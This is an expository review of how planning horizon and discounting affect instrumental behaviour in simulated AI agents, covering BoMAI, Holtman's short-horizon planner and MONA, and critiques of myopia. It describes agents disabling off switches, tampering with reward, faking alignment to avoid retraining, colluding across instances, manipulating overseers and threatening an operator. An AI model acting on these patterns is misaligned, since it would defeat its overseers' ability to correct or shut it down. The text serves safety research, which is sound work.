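# Horizon length and discounting sweeps in simulations of myopic AI agents

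## Horizons, discounting and instrumental behaviour in simulated agents

A myopic AI agent chooses its actions by considering only present or near-term reward. Researchers simulate such agents to find out how much certain feared behaviours, such as avoiding shutdown, gathering resources and tampering with the sensor that measures reward, depend on concern for the distant future. These behaviours are instrumental, meaning that the agent takes an action because it helps reach a later goal. An agent that disables its own off switch gains nothing from the act itself, but it collects reward afterwards while it keeps running. Gathering resources and tampering with a sensor likewise require the agent to give up reward or wait before it benefits.

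Theory alone does not settle whether a short-sighted agent has a motive to avoid shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reviews theorems by Turner and colleagues, and illustrates them with a small world in which an agent can enter a room on the right, a room on the left, or a shutdown state. Because the agent can never leave shutdown, going right is optimal at least as often as going left, and going left at least as often as shutting down, for most ways of drawing its goal at random. This ordering holds however short-sighted the agent is, but it allows ties, and a tie would mean no motive to avoid shutdown. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an agent that can either live with the risk of shutdown or fight it at some loss to itself. When the agent gives the future little weight, it gains very little by fighting.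 Simulations can examine this directly by changing only the agent's horizon.

### States, rewards and a three-state example

Most of these simulations use a Markov decision process, a model in which time moves in steps and the next situation, or state, depends only on the current state and the agent's action. In every state the agent has a set of actions, and after each action it receives a reward, which is a number. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state.

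The agent looks for the policy with the highest discounted sum of rewards, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines in the standard way. With r₀ as the reward for the present action, the sum is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1, and a reward k steps away counts γ^k as much as one now. To say that an agent "cares about" a reward means only that the reward enters this sum with some weight. (Many papers call γ itself the "discount rate". That invites confusion, because in ordinary usage a high discount rate marks the future down heavily, whereas a high γ hardly marks it down at all.)

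Suppose a machine has three states: exposed, guarded and off. In the exposed state, it can finish its job for a reward of 3, after which its owner switches it off permanently and it receives no further reward. Or it can use the step to disable the switch, which gives no reward but moves it to the guarded state, where it receives a reward of 2 at every step from then on.

Value iteration finds the best policy by working backwards. It starts by giving every state a value of 0, then repeatedly updates each state's value to the highest available sum of the immediate reward and γ times the next state's value. Without discounting (γ = 1), the first three updates run as follows.

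| Update | Exposed: finish the job | Exposed: disable the switch | Better choice | New value of guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 | finish | 2 |
| 2 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 2 = 2 | finish | 4 |
| 3 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 4 = 4 | disable | 6 |

Every update adds one step of foresight, so M updates give the best first action for an agent that counts exactly M rewards, including the present one. This machine leaves its switch alone when M is 1 or 2 and disables it when M is 3 or more, although its abilities and rewards are the same in every row. Discounting has a similar effect. If the updates continue until the values settle, disabling the switch is worth 2γ/(1−γ). This exceeds 3 when γ is above 0.6, so the machine then disables the switch.

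### Four settings that share one name

"Horizon" can refer to the discount factor, a hard cutoff, the length of an episode or the depth of a planner's search. A result about one may not apply to the others.

The discount factor and the hard cutoff both describe what the agent values. *Human irrationality* (2021) uses both to simulate short-sighted people. One simulated person has a reduced γ. Another performs only M value-iteration updates, and so weighs the first M rewards equally and ignores later ones. The two methods agree at the extreme, since γ = 0 and M = 1 both leave only the present reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that the methods otherwise differ, because discounting reduces the influence of later rewards smoothly, while a hard horizon keeps nearby rewards at high weight and excludes the rest.

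An episode is one run of the environment from start to reset, so its length is a property of the environment, not of the agent's preferences. Farquhar and colleagues built a gridworld (a simulated floor of square cells) in which an episode could last 50 steps, and they varied the agent's horizon, M, from 1 to 50. An agent with M = 1 could therefore make up to 50 short-sighted choices in a row. A short episode limits how far ahead even an undiscounted agent optimises, provided that its objective stops at the reset and no outer loop reintroduces longer-term incentives. An outer loop is a second process that selects or tunes learners using results from many episodes.

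Search depth is a limit on computation. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, used a planner that samples possible futures down to a chosen depth. Their environment held a large prize six steps away, and the planner needed a depth of at least 7 to find it, however much weight the agent gave to the future. A shallow search can also serve a far-sighted aim. The planner in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sums the rewards over a few steps, plus a learned estimate of the long-term value of the state where its plan ends. The designers included that estimate to keep short plans from being myopic. Reducing such a planner's search depth makes it less accurate but does not stop it from pursuing distant reward.

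Deeper search also does not always help. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only the planning depth of agents that had already been trained. The best depth was between 6 and 14 on all four tasks. At a depth of 20, returns on three of the four were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the usual setting, because errors in the agent's predictions compound as the plan gets longer. If an instrumental behaviour disappears when search depth changes, the cause may therefore be worse planning.

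### What 1/(1−γ) measures

A common rule of thumb converts a discount factor γ into a number of steps, 1/(1−γ). It gives 2 steps for γ = 0.5, 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The formula is the sum of all the discount weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, so an agent with γ = 0.9 gives the whole future as much total weight as ten undiscounted steps. *POMRL* (2022) and other papers use the term "effective planning horizon" for this quantity.

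The effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is an average, not a cutoff. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, mention a traditional justification for discounting: the agent acts as if it would die with probability 1−γ at each step. 1/(1−γ) is then the agent's life expectancy, which it will often outlive. Other definitions of the effective horizon give different numbers. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, counts the steps that hold half of the total weight. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), counts the steps that hold all but a chosen fraction ε, and the last column below uses ε = 1%.

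| γ | 1/(1−γ) | Weight lying beyond that many steps | Steps holding half the weight | Steps holding 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 25% | 1 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% | 7 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 69 | 459 |

Even in the last column, a large enough reward can make up for its distance. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1,000 ten steps away still counts for 1,000 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.98. An agent whose horizon is 2 by the rule of thumb would therefore give up a reward of 0.9 now to get it. An agent with a hard horizon of M = 10 would ignore that later reward, however large it was.

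Reading γ as a chance of survival also explains why an agent might have a motive to resist shutdown. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, an agent that faces a probability p of shutdown at each step has an effective discount factor of γ(1−p). With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.1, this is 0.891, which shortens the rule-of-thumb horizon from 100 steps to about 9. The agent cannot change γ, but it may be able to reduce p, which is valuable when γ is high.

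### Replanning and the moving window

Most agents with a hard horizon replan after every step. They work out the best N steps, take the first, and plan again from the state they reach, so the planning window moves forward with them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes such an agent as a safety design. It acts for an unlimited time but plans only N steps ahead, so it never builds a capability that would bring a net benefit only after more than N steps. Lattimore and Hutter distinguish this moving window from a fixed lifetime, in which the last step that counts is fixed in time and the window shrinks as the agent approaches it.

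A moving window can make an agent abandon its own plans. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, the agent can cash in immediately for 1/2, wait one step for 2/3, wait two steps for 3/4, and so on. An agent that counts only rewards from the current step and the next plans to wait one step and collect 2/3. When that step comes, the same comparison favours waiting again, so the agent never cashes in and earns nothing. A discounting agent avoids this because all of its weights shrink in the same proportion as time passes, which keeps its ranking of plans the same. With γ = 0.9, it waits two steps and then cashes in. Lattimore and Hutter add that serious cases seem rare among game-playing programs, which routinely search to a fixed depth.

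The example matters for simulations because an agent with a moving window may plan an instrumental action at every step and never take it, so its plans can show instrumental behaviour that its actions don't. Farquhar and colleagues also note that when M is above 1, rewards beyond the window still have some influence, because they shape what the agent will do in its next few steps, which lie inside the current window. They call this effect hard to predict, though probably more benign than ordinary long-horizon optimisation.

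### A short-sighted agent and short-sighted training

When a program computes its policy by value iteration, the experimenter sets γ or M and knows exactly what the agent values. For a trained neural network, by contrast, γ is a setting of the training process that determines how far back a later reward reinforces earlier actions. The finished network contains no discount parameter that an experimenter could read.

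The claim that an agent is myopic is easily confused with the weaker claim that its training was myopic. *Open Problems with Myopia* defines a "time-limited myopic" agent as one with a time discount rate of zero (in the terms used here, γ = 0). Its example is an agent that imitates a human and would never imitate badly now to make its later imitation easier. Myopic training, in which each action is reinforced only by immediate or near-term reward, shows only that the agent was not rewarded in training for setting up later gains. Farquhar and colleagues, whose method relies on such training, warn that the resulting agents can still follow policies that work over longer periods. They compare language models, which learn to predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and yet produce coherent paragraphs. According to them, the method removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacking,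 in which an agent uses early actions to set up high measured reward that it later gets in an undesired way, but does not guarantee that the agent never does this.

When M = 1, any action by an exact solver that still looks instrumental must either bring an immediate reward or result from a tie. In a trained network, such an action could also come from earlier training or from how the network generalises.

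### How a sweep works

A sweep is a series of runs that are identical except for one setting, here γ or M. Lamont and colleagues ran a simple sweep of γ from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, keeping the environment, the search depth of 10 and the 10,000 samples per search unchanged. Their agent could take a reward of 4 at every step, or forgo it for six steps and receive 1,000. It knew the rules of its environment from the start, so learning errors could not affect the result. Up to γ = 0.4, the agent always took the small reward and finished 200 steps with a total of 792. From 0.6 upwards, it always pursued the large reward and finished with 33,000. At 0.5 its choices were inconsistent, which they attributed to inaccuracy in the search.

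The search probably moved the switching point as well. At γ = 0.4, the large reward has a discounted value of 1,000 × 0.4⁵, or about 10, while an endless run of 4s adds up to less than 7. An exact solver would therefore wait for the large reward at γ = 0.4, and would switch at a γ of about 0.36.

A sweep can also miss changes in behaviour if its discount settings are too far apart. One decision problem in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an immediate reward of 10 on the left, or rewards of 0, 50 and −50 in sequence on the right. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. A sweep that tested only 0.1 and 0.9 would find left preferred at both settings and miss the switch to right in between. Behaviour can also change within a narrow range near 1. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*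 (2026) compared an agent that values information for its own sake with one that plans for reward alone, running both at every setting. On two diagnosis-like tasks, the agents behaved identically at γ = 0.9, but at 0.99 the information-valuing agent's success rate was higher by 7 percentage points on one task and 22 on the other. Running both agents at each setting made it possible to distinguish a general effect of discounting from an effect specific to one design.

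A discounting sweep also needs to score every agent with the same measure. A lower γ shrinks the discounted sum even if the agent behaves exactly as before, so discounted scores from different settings are not comparable. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) avoids this problem by giving the planner a reduced discount factor but scoring it with the environment's own. Intermediate planning values performed best there when the planner's model was inaccurate, so a shorter horizon does not always reduce performance.

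Before the runs begin, the experimenter also needs to define when an instrumental act has "vanished". For an exact solver, the definition can be that the best policy doesn't include the act from any starting state, with a stated rule for ties. Trained agents explore and vary from run to run, so the experimenter has to measure how often they perform the act over many runs and compare that with how often an agent moving at random would do it, for example by blocking a camera by chance.

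An agent that avoids the instrumental act may also fail at its task. With a horizon of one step (M = 1) and no reward for walking towards a box, an agent has no reason to walk towards it, so it neither interferes with the camera nor does the job. Farquhar and colleagues therefore sort the behaviour in their gridworld into three outcomes: failure to solve the task, the desired behaviour and reward hacking. In a version without approval reward (reward for how promising an overseer judges an action to be, given without waiting for its results), the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all. Counting only hacking would have scored the idle agents as safe. A short horizon is useful only if, at some settings, the agent does the job without the instrumental act, and a sweep that records all three outcomes can show whether such settings exist.

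## The case that a short horizon removes the motive

An instrumental action usually sacrifices some present reward, c, for a benefit, b, that arrives k steps later. A discounting agent gains from the action only if γ^k × b is greater than c. An agent with a hard horizon gains only if b is greater than c and the benefit arrives within its M-step window, so k is at most M − 1. When γ = 0 or M = 1, the later benefit has no weight, however large it is, so any action that reduces present reward is a loss.

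A myopic agent needs no rule against disabling its off switch. It may correctly predict that it would earn more reward by staying on, but it has no reason to act on that prediction if the extra reward comes after its horizon. The main attraction of this argument is that it does not depend on the agent being ignorant or on anyone catching it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a myopic agent may know of a reward hack that nobody could detect and still have no reason to use it if the reward comes after its horizon.

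The same reasoning covers deception. A system that behaves well only to get deployed gives up something now for freedom later. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that long horizons make such sacrifices easier to justify and leave more time to gain and use power. Carlsmith adds that myopic planners are more likely than far-sighted ones to give up a form of power once they are done with it. Keeping power usually takes effort, which an agent has no reason to make if it will not need that power again within its horizon.

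Carlsmith claims only that a shorter horizon weakens the incentives, and a very capable system could still do a lot of harm in a short time. Three proposals that are more formal aim for a stronger result by specifying exactly where the agent's concern ends.

### Boxed Myopic AI

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter proposed Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI), a design they developed further in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021). They started from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes and chooses actions to maximise its expected reward. If AIXI found a way to take over the world and set its own reward to the maximum, it would do so. BoMAI is meant to be as intelligent as AIXI but without this motive.

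BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts by printing text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has m steps, and at each step BoMAI chooses the action that maximises the expected undiscounted sum of rewards from that step to the end of the episode. Its horizon therefore shortens as the episode goes on and never extends into the next one.

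The door stays locked until the episode is over. If the operator presses the button to open it, the computer first completes the episode by giving a reward of 0 for every remaining step, and then the door opens. It locks again when an operator starts the next episode.

Cohen and colleagues argue that this arrangement leaves BoMAI with no use for power outside the room. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the episode is over and its rewards are fixed. Getting the operator to leave early cannot help, since 0 is the lowest possible reward. They call such an agent "unambitious" and say it is an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with goals tend to seek power.

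However, BoMAI has to learn how its world works, and the model it learns could be wrong. The computer stores each reward in memory, so BoMAI might model its reward as the stored number rather than the one the operator gave. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit all the evidence so far. With the wrong model, BoMAI could try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later alter the memory.

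Cohen and colleagues favour the harmless theory by penalising world-models for the memory they use during an episode, while allowing them unlimited memory between episodes. A model that treats the outside world as frozen while the door is shut can leave all its calculations about that world until the episode ends, so it receives a smaller penalty than one that tracks outside events throughout. Cohen and colleagues call a model "benign" if its predicted rewards do not depend on outside events caused by the current episode's actions. They prove that, as the penalty becomes more severe, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1.

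The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The true environment is among the models that BoMAI considers, and the true behaviour of its human mentor is among the policies it considers. This makes BoMAI impossible to run in practice, since it would have to simulate the entire world many times over.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than a perfectly accurate model of the true environment.
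- Nobody has tampered with the computer, and no information leaves the room while the door is shut. The proposed room has a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between them.

The memory assumption is the least certain. For each of ten standard control tasks, Cohen and colleagues found the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median. Networks for the three simplest tasks, with two to four state variables, had layers 8 to 24 units wide. For the two tasks with 24 variables, the widths were 400 and 1,600. This fits the idea that bigger environments take more memory to model, but these are separate tasks, and the assumption is about one environment contained within another. Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

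The theorem also applies only in the long run and sets no date by which BoMAI becomes unambitious. For the early period, the paper argues informally that BoMAI would quickly learn that an open door means no more reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as a human mentor would, so its safety doesn't come merely from being idle. The mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, and BoMAI asks for this help less often as it learns. But BoMAI may earn its reward by giving answers that are convincing and wrong. It might also threaten the operator with harm outside the room unless the reward is high. Cohen and colleagues reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This assumes that the operator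 recognises it as a threat.

### A planner whose model stops after N steps

Holtman's short-time-horizon agent doesn't need a sealed room or episodes. The design separates the "learning world", the environment in which the agent acts and gathers observations, from the "planning world", the model it uses to work out what to do. Designers normally try to make the planning world as accurate as possible, but Holtman makes it inaccurate on purpose by ending it after N steps.

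Each time the agent replans, it builds a new planning world that covers the next N steps. Its predictions for those steps can be as accurate as its learning allows. The planning world is wrong only in that it ends after step N.

Holtman gives three safety benefits of a short horizon. Overseers can interpret the agent's actions more easily, because they do not have to consider whether an odd action is meant to bring a benefit more than N steps later. Mistakes in the reward function also matter less, because giving the wrong value to events that can happen only in the far future has no immediate effect on safety. Finally, short-sightedness is a weakness that people could exploit if they ever had to fight the agent.

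The limits Holtman discusses apply to all designs that plan in a deliberately altered world. In one such design, the stop button does nothing in the planning world, so the agent has no direct reason to protect itself from the button. It could still damage the button in pursuit of something else, because its learned model is wrong, or through a random exploratory action. Model errors and unsafe exploration can affect almost any agent that learns as it acts, and a short horizon prevents neither.

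Holtman also warns that an agent builds sub-agents to increase its own reward and has no reason to give them the safety mechanisms that constrain it. Similarly, a sub-agent worth building within N steps need not have a short horizon itself. Holtman concludes that no technique can provably reduce such risks to zero, and recommends several independent safeguards.

The cutoff also has practical difficulties. Planning in multi-step chunks is faster, but makes some imagined futures run slightly longer or shorter than N steps. According to the forum discussion *Graphical World Models, Counterfactuals and Machine Learning*, some learned models could be so hard to interpret that designers could not reliably approximate the cutoff. Choosing N is also a problem. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a forum post on preventing deception, accepts that a fixed planning horizon should help, but says nobody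 knows how to set its length.

### Control incentives and the one-step theorem

Farquhar and colleagues combine myopic training with approval reward in a method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). Their theorem about MONA uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. The diagram has three kinds of node, which represent the agent's decision, the utilities it maximises, and everything else.

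In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) describe an algorithm that recommends posts to a user to get clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, and also indirectly by changing the user's opinions. The indirect effect exists if the number of clicks would change when the user saw the same posts but held the opinions that some other posts would have produced. In that case, the algorithm can influence its utility through the user's opinions, and it has what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive.

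They also prove a simple test for diagrams with a single decision. A control incentive over a variable X is possible if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility. Even with such a path, the incentive may not exist, depending on the numbers in the diagram.

To apply the test, call the present action a₁, the state it leads to s₁, and the states after that s₂, s₃ and so on. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every later reward is a utility. The diagram therefore contains paths such as

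a₁ → s₁ → s₂ → s₃ → r₃

and a similar path runs through every later state and reward. The agent can have a control incentive over all of them.

A one-step learner has only two utilities, the immediate reward r₁ and the approval A₁. Its diagram contains these two paths:

a₁ → s₁ → r₁

a₁ → s₁ → A₁

A control incentive over s₂ would require a path from a₁ through s₂ to r₁ or A₁. Every arrow out of s₂ leads to something later, so no such path exists and the learner has no control incentive over s₂. The same argument applies to every later state and reward, which proves the theorem.

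The learner still has an incentive to control s₁, r₁ and A₁. It may, for example, try to convince a human overseer that an action will turn out well. MONA therefore does not prevent single-step reward hacking.

The proof also requires the overseer to give approval before the results of the action are known. If the overseer waits to see what happens and then scores the action, an arrow runs from s₂ to A₁ and creates the path whose absence the proof relies on.

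Approval also makes a one-step learner useful. Suppose the approval for an action equals the expected future reward an expert would collect after it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the learner then does at least as well as the expert, because choosing the action with the highest sum of reward and approval is one round of improvement on the expert's policy. If the expert's policy is optimal, the learner's is too.

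This last result shows how much depends on the overseer. A short horizon removes the learner's own motive, but an overseer who values the wrong things can supply another. The three-state machine can finish its job or disable its off switch. With γ = 0.9, the guarded state is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so an approval score based purely on future reward would give 0.9 × 20 = 18 for disabling the switch. Finishing the job brings a reward of 3 and no approval, so the one-step learner would disable the switch, even though it has no incentive to control any later state.

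Even with a good overseer, a short-sighted agent might set up a longer reward hack by accident, if the first part yields high reward within its window. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than an agent that searches for such hacks.

### What the three designs have in common

All three arguments require that nothing after the window can affect the score the agent is maximising now. BoMAI relies on the door and on rewards that nobody can alter later. Holtman's planning world contains no later events, and MONA's approval must not depend on what happens later. The window also has to end where the designers set it, and Carlsmith notes that a system might stop and restart its own internal clock. An outer loop that selected agents by their results over many windows would let later results shape the agents, which none of the three designs does.

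They also require the agent to optimise only what its designers specified. BoMAI and Holtman's planner do this by definition, since each calculates the best action for a stated objective. The MONA theorem describes the incentives that the training objective creates, but a trained network might pursue a different objective.

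## The case that a short horizon is not enough

Critics accept that a reward outside an agent's horizon has no weight in its objective, but they doubt that a short horizon in the objective or the training rule guarantees short-sighted behaviour. The optimistic argument depends on four assumptions: later events do not affect the present score, the window ends where the designers set it, the agent pursues only the objective they specified, and the agent weighs only what its action causes. Each route back to long-horizon behaviour involves the failure of one of these assumptions.

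A small simulation could show some of the routes using a hard-coded optimiser, which calculates the best action for a known objective. Others need a learned agent, whose goals come from training.

### Foresight in the approval score

As the three-state machine illustrated, approval based on future reward can restore a motive that a short horizon removed. A designer can in fact convert any approval score into an ordinary reward that leads a far-sighted learner to the same behaviour. If A(s, a) is the approval for action a in state s, and s′ is the next state, the reward is

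R = A(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in s′)

A far-sighted learner that sums these rewards with discount factor γ learns to value each action at exactly A(s, a). In the three-state machine with γ = 0.9, if each action's approval score is its full long-run value, the scores are 3 for finishing the job, 18 for disabling the switch and 20 for a step in the guarded state. The formula then gives 3 for finishing, 18 − 0.9 × 20 = 0 for disabling and 20 − 0.9 × 20 = 2 for a guarded step, which are the machine's original rewards. A one-step learner trained on the approval scores and a far-sighted learner trained on the rewards would both disable the switch, and both would benefit from working out which actions lead to valuable states.

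According to this argument, a training signal can still reflect long-term outcomes after later rewards are removed from it. An exact solver with M = 1 can show this, but the simulation needs an approval score calculated from long-run value and a world where an instrumental act increases that value.

The equivalence also works in the other direction, which weakens it as an objection. If the overseer gives no approval for disabling the switch, the matching reward penalises the far-sighted learner for disabling it. The objection therefore depends on which scores people are likely to give. A simple reward, such as a point for every berry collected, gives a far-sighted agent reasons its designer never considered for gathering power, whereas a mistaken approval usually reinforces only a mistaken action. One boat-racing program went in circles to collect points, which a person scoring its actions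 would not have approved.

However, an overseer who can recognise bad behaviour could also penalise it through an ordinary reward. Approval is also harder to give, since designers who train a Go program by reward need only recognise a win, while those who train it by approval need to know how good each move is. An overseer who can judge the moves of a very capable agent is probably estimating their consequences, which brings back the long-term goal. Defenders of myopic training can answer that people often judge actions by habit or rule, and that an overseer with AI assistance might stay ahead of the agent. Nobody has settled whether such judgements are good enough to train highly capable agents.

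Forecasting can also expose the overseer to manipulation. *Open Problems with Myopia* adapts an example from Richard Ngo in which an agent plans a novel containing pro-AI propaganda. The agent writes one paragraph at a time and receives approval before it writes the next. To judge whether the first paragraph opens a bestseller, the overseer predicts the rest of the book. The propaganda in that prediction persuades the overseer, who then approves the first paragraph more strongly. The one-step theorem about MONA still holds, because the overseer's forecast of the later paragraphs affects the score but the paragraphs themselves never do. An overseer who avoided predicting the propaganda would be safer from it but worse at judging the work.

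A simulation of this would need an overseer that runs the agent's policy forward before scoring each action, and whose scores depend on the results. The agent itself could be an exact one-step solver.

### Cooperation between instances

In the main thought experiment in *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing a button gives an agent a reward of 1 in its own episode and reduces the reward of the agent in the next episode by 10. An agent that cares only about its own episode should always press the button. Not pressing counts as the failure here because, like deception, it gives up reward now for reward later.

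If the agents in successive episodes reason alike and know it, an agent that presses can infer that its predecessor pressed too, which leaves it with 1 − 10 = −9. An agent that refrains can infer that its predecessor refrained, which leaves it with 0. Refraining therefore looks better by 9, even though the agent gives the future no weight. This reasoning, called superrationality, doesn't require perfect copies. With these numbers, refraining looks better whenever the agent would think its predecessor more than 10 percentage points likelier to have pressed if it pressed than if it refrained.

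This route assumes that an agent weighs more than what its action causes, since the predecessor has already acted. A standard solver treats the predecessor's choice as fixed, so it will press. To get the other result, the programmer would have to give the agent a decision rule that treats its own choice as evidence about its copies, or have it choose one policy for all of them. That simulation would show what the rule implies, but not that agents tend to adopt it.

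Uncertainty can have a similar effect without any unusual decision rule. Suppose pressing takes a reward of 10 from every agent after step 1,000, and an agent doesn't know which step it is on. If it gives probability p to being past step 1,000, it expects to gain 1 and lose 10p, so it refrains when p is above 10%. We therefore can't assume that a penalty set for later steps lies outside the agent's window. In the case of deception, the agent would be unsure whether it is in training or already deployed. A simulation can show this effect with a hard-coded optimiser if it hides the current step from the optimiser.

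In another example, two myopic agents, Alice and Bob, each choose to cooperate or defect. There is a 50% chance that the environment swaps their actions before handing out rewards. Alice's expected rewards are as follows.

| Choices | No swapping | 50% chance of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 1 |
| Alice cooperates, Bob defects | −1 | 0.5 |
| Alice defects, Bob cooperates | 2 | 0.5 |
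| Both defect | −1 | −1 |

Without swapping, Alice never does worse by defecting. If the chance of a swap is above one third, she does better by cooperating, whatever Bob does. Her cooperation looks generous but comes entirely from immediate self-interest.

In a stranger case, one button ends the environment and gives the agent a reward of 1, while another reduces its reward by 1 and gives the previous episode's agent 10. The agent might suspect that it is in a simulation its past self is running to decide whether to let it exist, and could then choose the button that rewards its predecessor. An experiment testing for this would have to include the earlier agent, its prediction, and its power to act on that prediction.

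*Open Problems with Myopia* suggests giving agents a "dumb" decision theory. Such an agent would always defect against its copies, never doubt which agent it is, and never turn itself into an agent without these traits. Causal decision theory, which ranks actions by their effects, provides the first trait but not the last. A causal agent may want to become one that cooperates, because cooperating agents do better on some problems. With M = 1, though, that change would have to benefit the agent within a single step. The post also suggests that BoMAI might avoid doubts about which agent it is because it plans with only its most likely world-model. A commenter objects that this fails if the most likely model places the agent inside a simulation.

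Ordinary reinforcement learning may discourage this sort of cooperation, because it reinforces individual actions and gives no credit for helping other instances. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers an agent that chooses each action only for that action's own return. If some of its actions seized control of the reward system, the agent would have no selfish reason to reward the earlier actions that helped, and in theory training selects agents that wouldn't. But rewarding them would by then require almost no sacrifice, so even a slight regard for other actions could sustain the bargain. Redwood Research considers such collusion quite plausible, though it would require complicated coordination across actions, and at each one the agent might prefer to leave the risk to the others.

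### Trade, selection and commitment

A stamp-collecting AI could be rewarded each evening for the number of stamps it collected that day. If a dealer offers it stamps today in return for a guarantee of payment tomorrow, the AI has a reason to arrange the payment even though it gives tomorrow no weight, because doing so gets it stamps today. Similarly, if someone gave the three-state machine an immediate reward of 4 for proof that it would still be running tomorrow, it would get more from disabling the switch than the 3 it gets for finishing the job, even with M = 1.

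Here a prediction about later events affects the present score, which the optimistic argument rules out. A hard-coded optimiser is enough to show this in a simulation where a partner pays in advance and the agent can commit itself to later actions.

An outer loop can reward patience directly. Suppose 100 stamp collectors train in parallel. Every 10 days, gradient descent adjusts each network in the direction that would have raised its daily rewards. Every 50 days, an outer loop copies the 50 best collectors over the 50 worst. The daily reward gives no credit for cultivating a supplier who delivers next week, but the 50-day comparison does, so the effective window is longer than the one the designers set. The outer loop could also favour more patient agents without neural networks, in a population of exact solvers with different values of γ.

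The collector that makes the investment must also be the one that benefits. Under *IID vs Myopia*, a post on how to define short-sightedness, one commenter argued that evolutionary selection would favour models that make later tasks easier. The commenter withdrew the argument after a reply pointed out that every model in the population would get the easier tasks, so the models that had done the work would gain no advantage. A simulation therefore needs to give each collector its own suppliers, which carry over from day to day. Even then, selection might spread habits that happened to help in the past, without any collector planning ahead. Experiments with population-based training, which uses this kind of selection, have looked for such effects.

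A short horizon might also fall short because an agent's present and later choices can conflict. *IID vs Myopia* calls an objective myopic if the weight that decision n gives to reward i cannot be written in terms of i alone. A moving window fits this definition because the weight of a reward changes as the window moves. With M = 3, the reward at step 10 counts for nothing at step 5 but counts fully at step 8. The discussion raises the possibility that systems will often modify themselves to remove such inconsistencies.

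This would not necessarily make them far-sighted. The two-step agent that keeps postponing its cash prize would gain by committing to collect 2/3 at the next step, but the commitment serves only its present window. An agent with M = 1 has no stake in its later choices, and one with ordinary discounting is already consistent. A hard-coded optimiser could show the effect if M were at least 2, the agent correctly predicted its own later choices, and the environment offered a way to commit. To show a longer horizon as well, the simulation would also have to give the agent a reason to extend its window.

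### Routes that need a learned agent

In the remaining routes, the agent does not pursue the objective its designers specified. These routes cannot occur in a hard-coded optimiser, because its objective is whatever the programmer wrote.

Training may favour a long-term goal such as "collect stamps" over "collect stamps until 11:59 tonight" because a goal without a deadline is simpler. The two goals earn the same reward as long as training never offers a choice between stamps today and more stamps later. If it does, an agent with the long-term goal loses reward by waiting, and gradient descent will tend to correct it. An experiment to test this would therefore have to leave such choices out of training and introduce them afterwards.

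A collector built from a language model could also adopt the long-term aims of a person it imitates, such as an entrepreneur planning a stamp business. An experimenter could test this by training a model first on the behaviour of far-sighted agents and then on daily rewards.

Training could also lengthen an agent's horizon less directly, through deception. Suppose the collector has learned to want only blue stamps, and its daily reward suffers because it passes up other colours. Gradient descent could correct the goal, or it could make the collector care about blue stamps on later days as well. If the collector then understood its training, it might gather every colour for now to avoid being modified, and pursue blue stamps once training was over. Either change raises today's reward. Which one happens depends on which is easier to make, and extending an existing goal might be easier than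 specifying the right one. Testing this would require a learner that can model its own training, a wrong goal that lowers its reward, and a later period without updates.

The agent may also be wrong about where its episode ends. Redwood Research defines an episode, for this purpose, as all the actions that share a reward, even if they are spread over separate transcripts. An agent that cares only about its current episode might treat its whole deployment as a single episode, which would leave far more time to gain power than its designers intended. An experiment could train agents on episodes with unclear endings and then measure how far ahead they look when giving up immediate reward for later gains.

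Even a truly short-sighted learned agent can have an unsuitable goal, such as not pressing the button. *Open Problems with Myopia* notes that any sequence of actions fits some myopic utility function, so knowing that an agent is myopic cannot guarantee that it is safe. The post describes the more worrying examples as unlikely in practice, because a goal such as "do well in training" seems more complicated than most objectives that training would produce.

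### Whether short-sightedness is natural

A broader objection is that long-term thinking is convergent, meaning that many different ways of building a capable agent lead to it. Highly capable but short-sighted agents would then be possible but unnatural, and hard to build. Even an agent that cares only about the next minute will model a rock as something that lasts for years, because that is the easiest way to predict the rock. If knowledge of the long term comes this easily, the argument goes, concern for it may come too, since nobody knows how to build an agent with the knowledge but not the concern.

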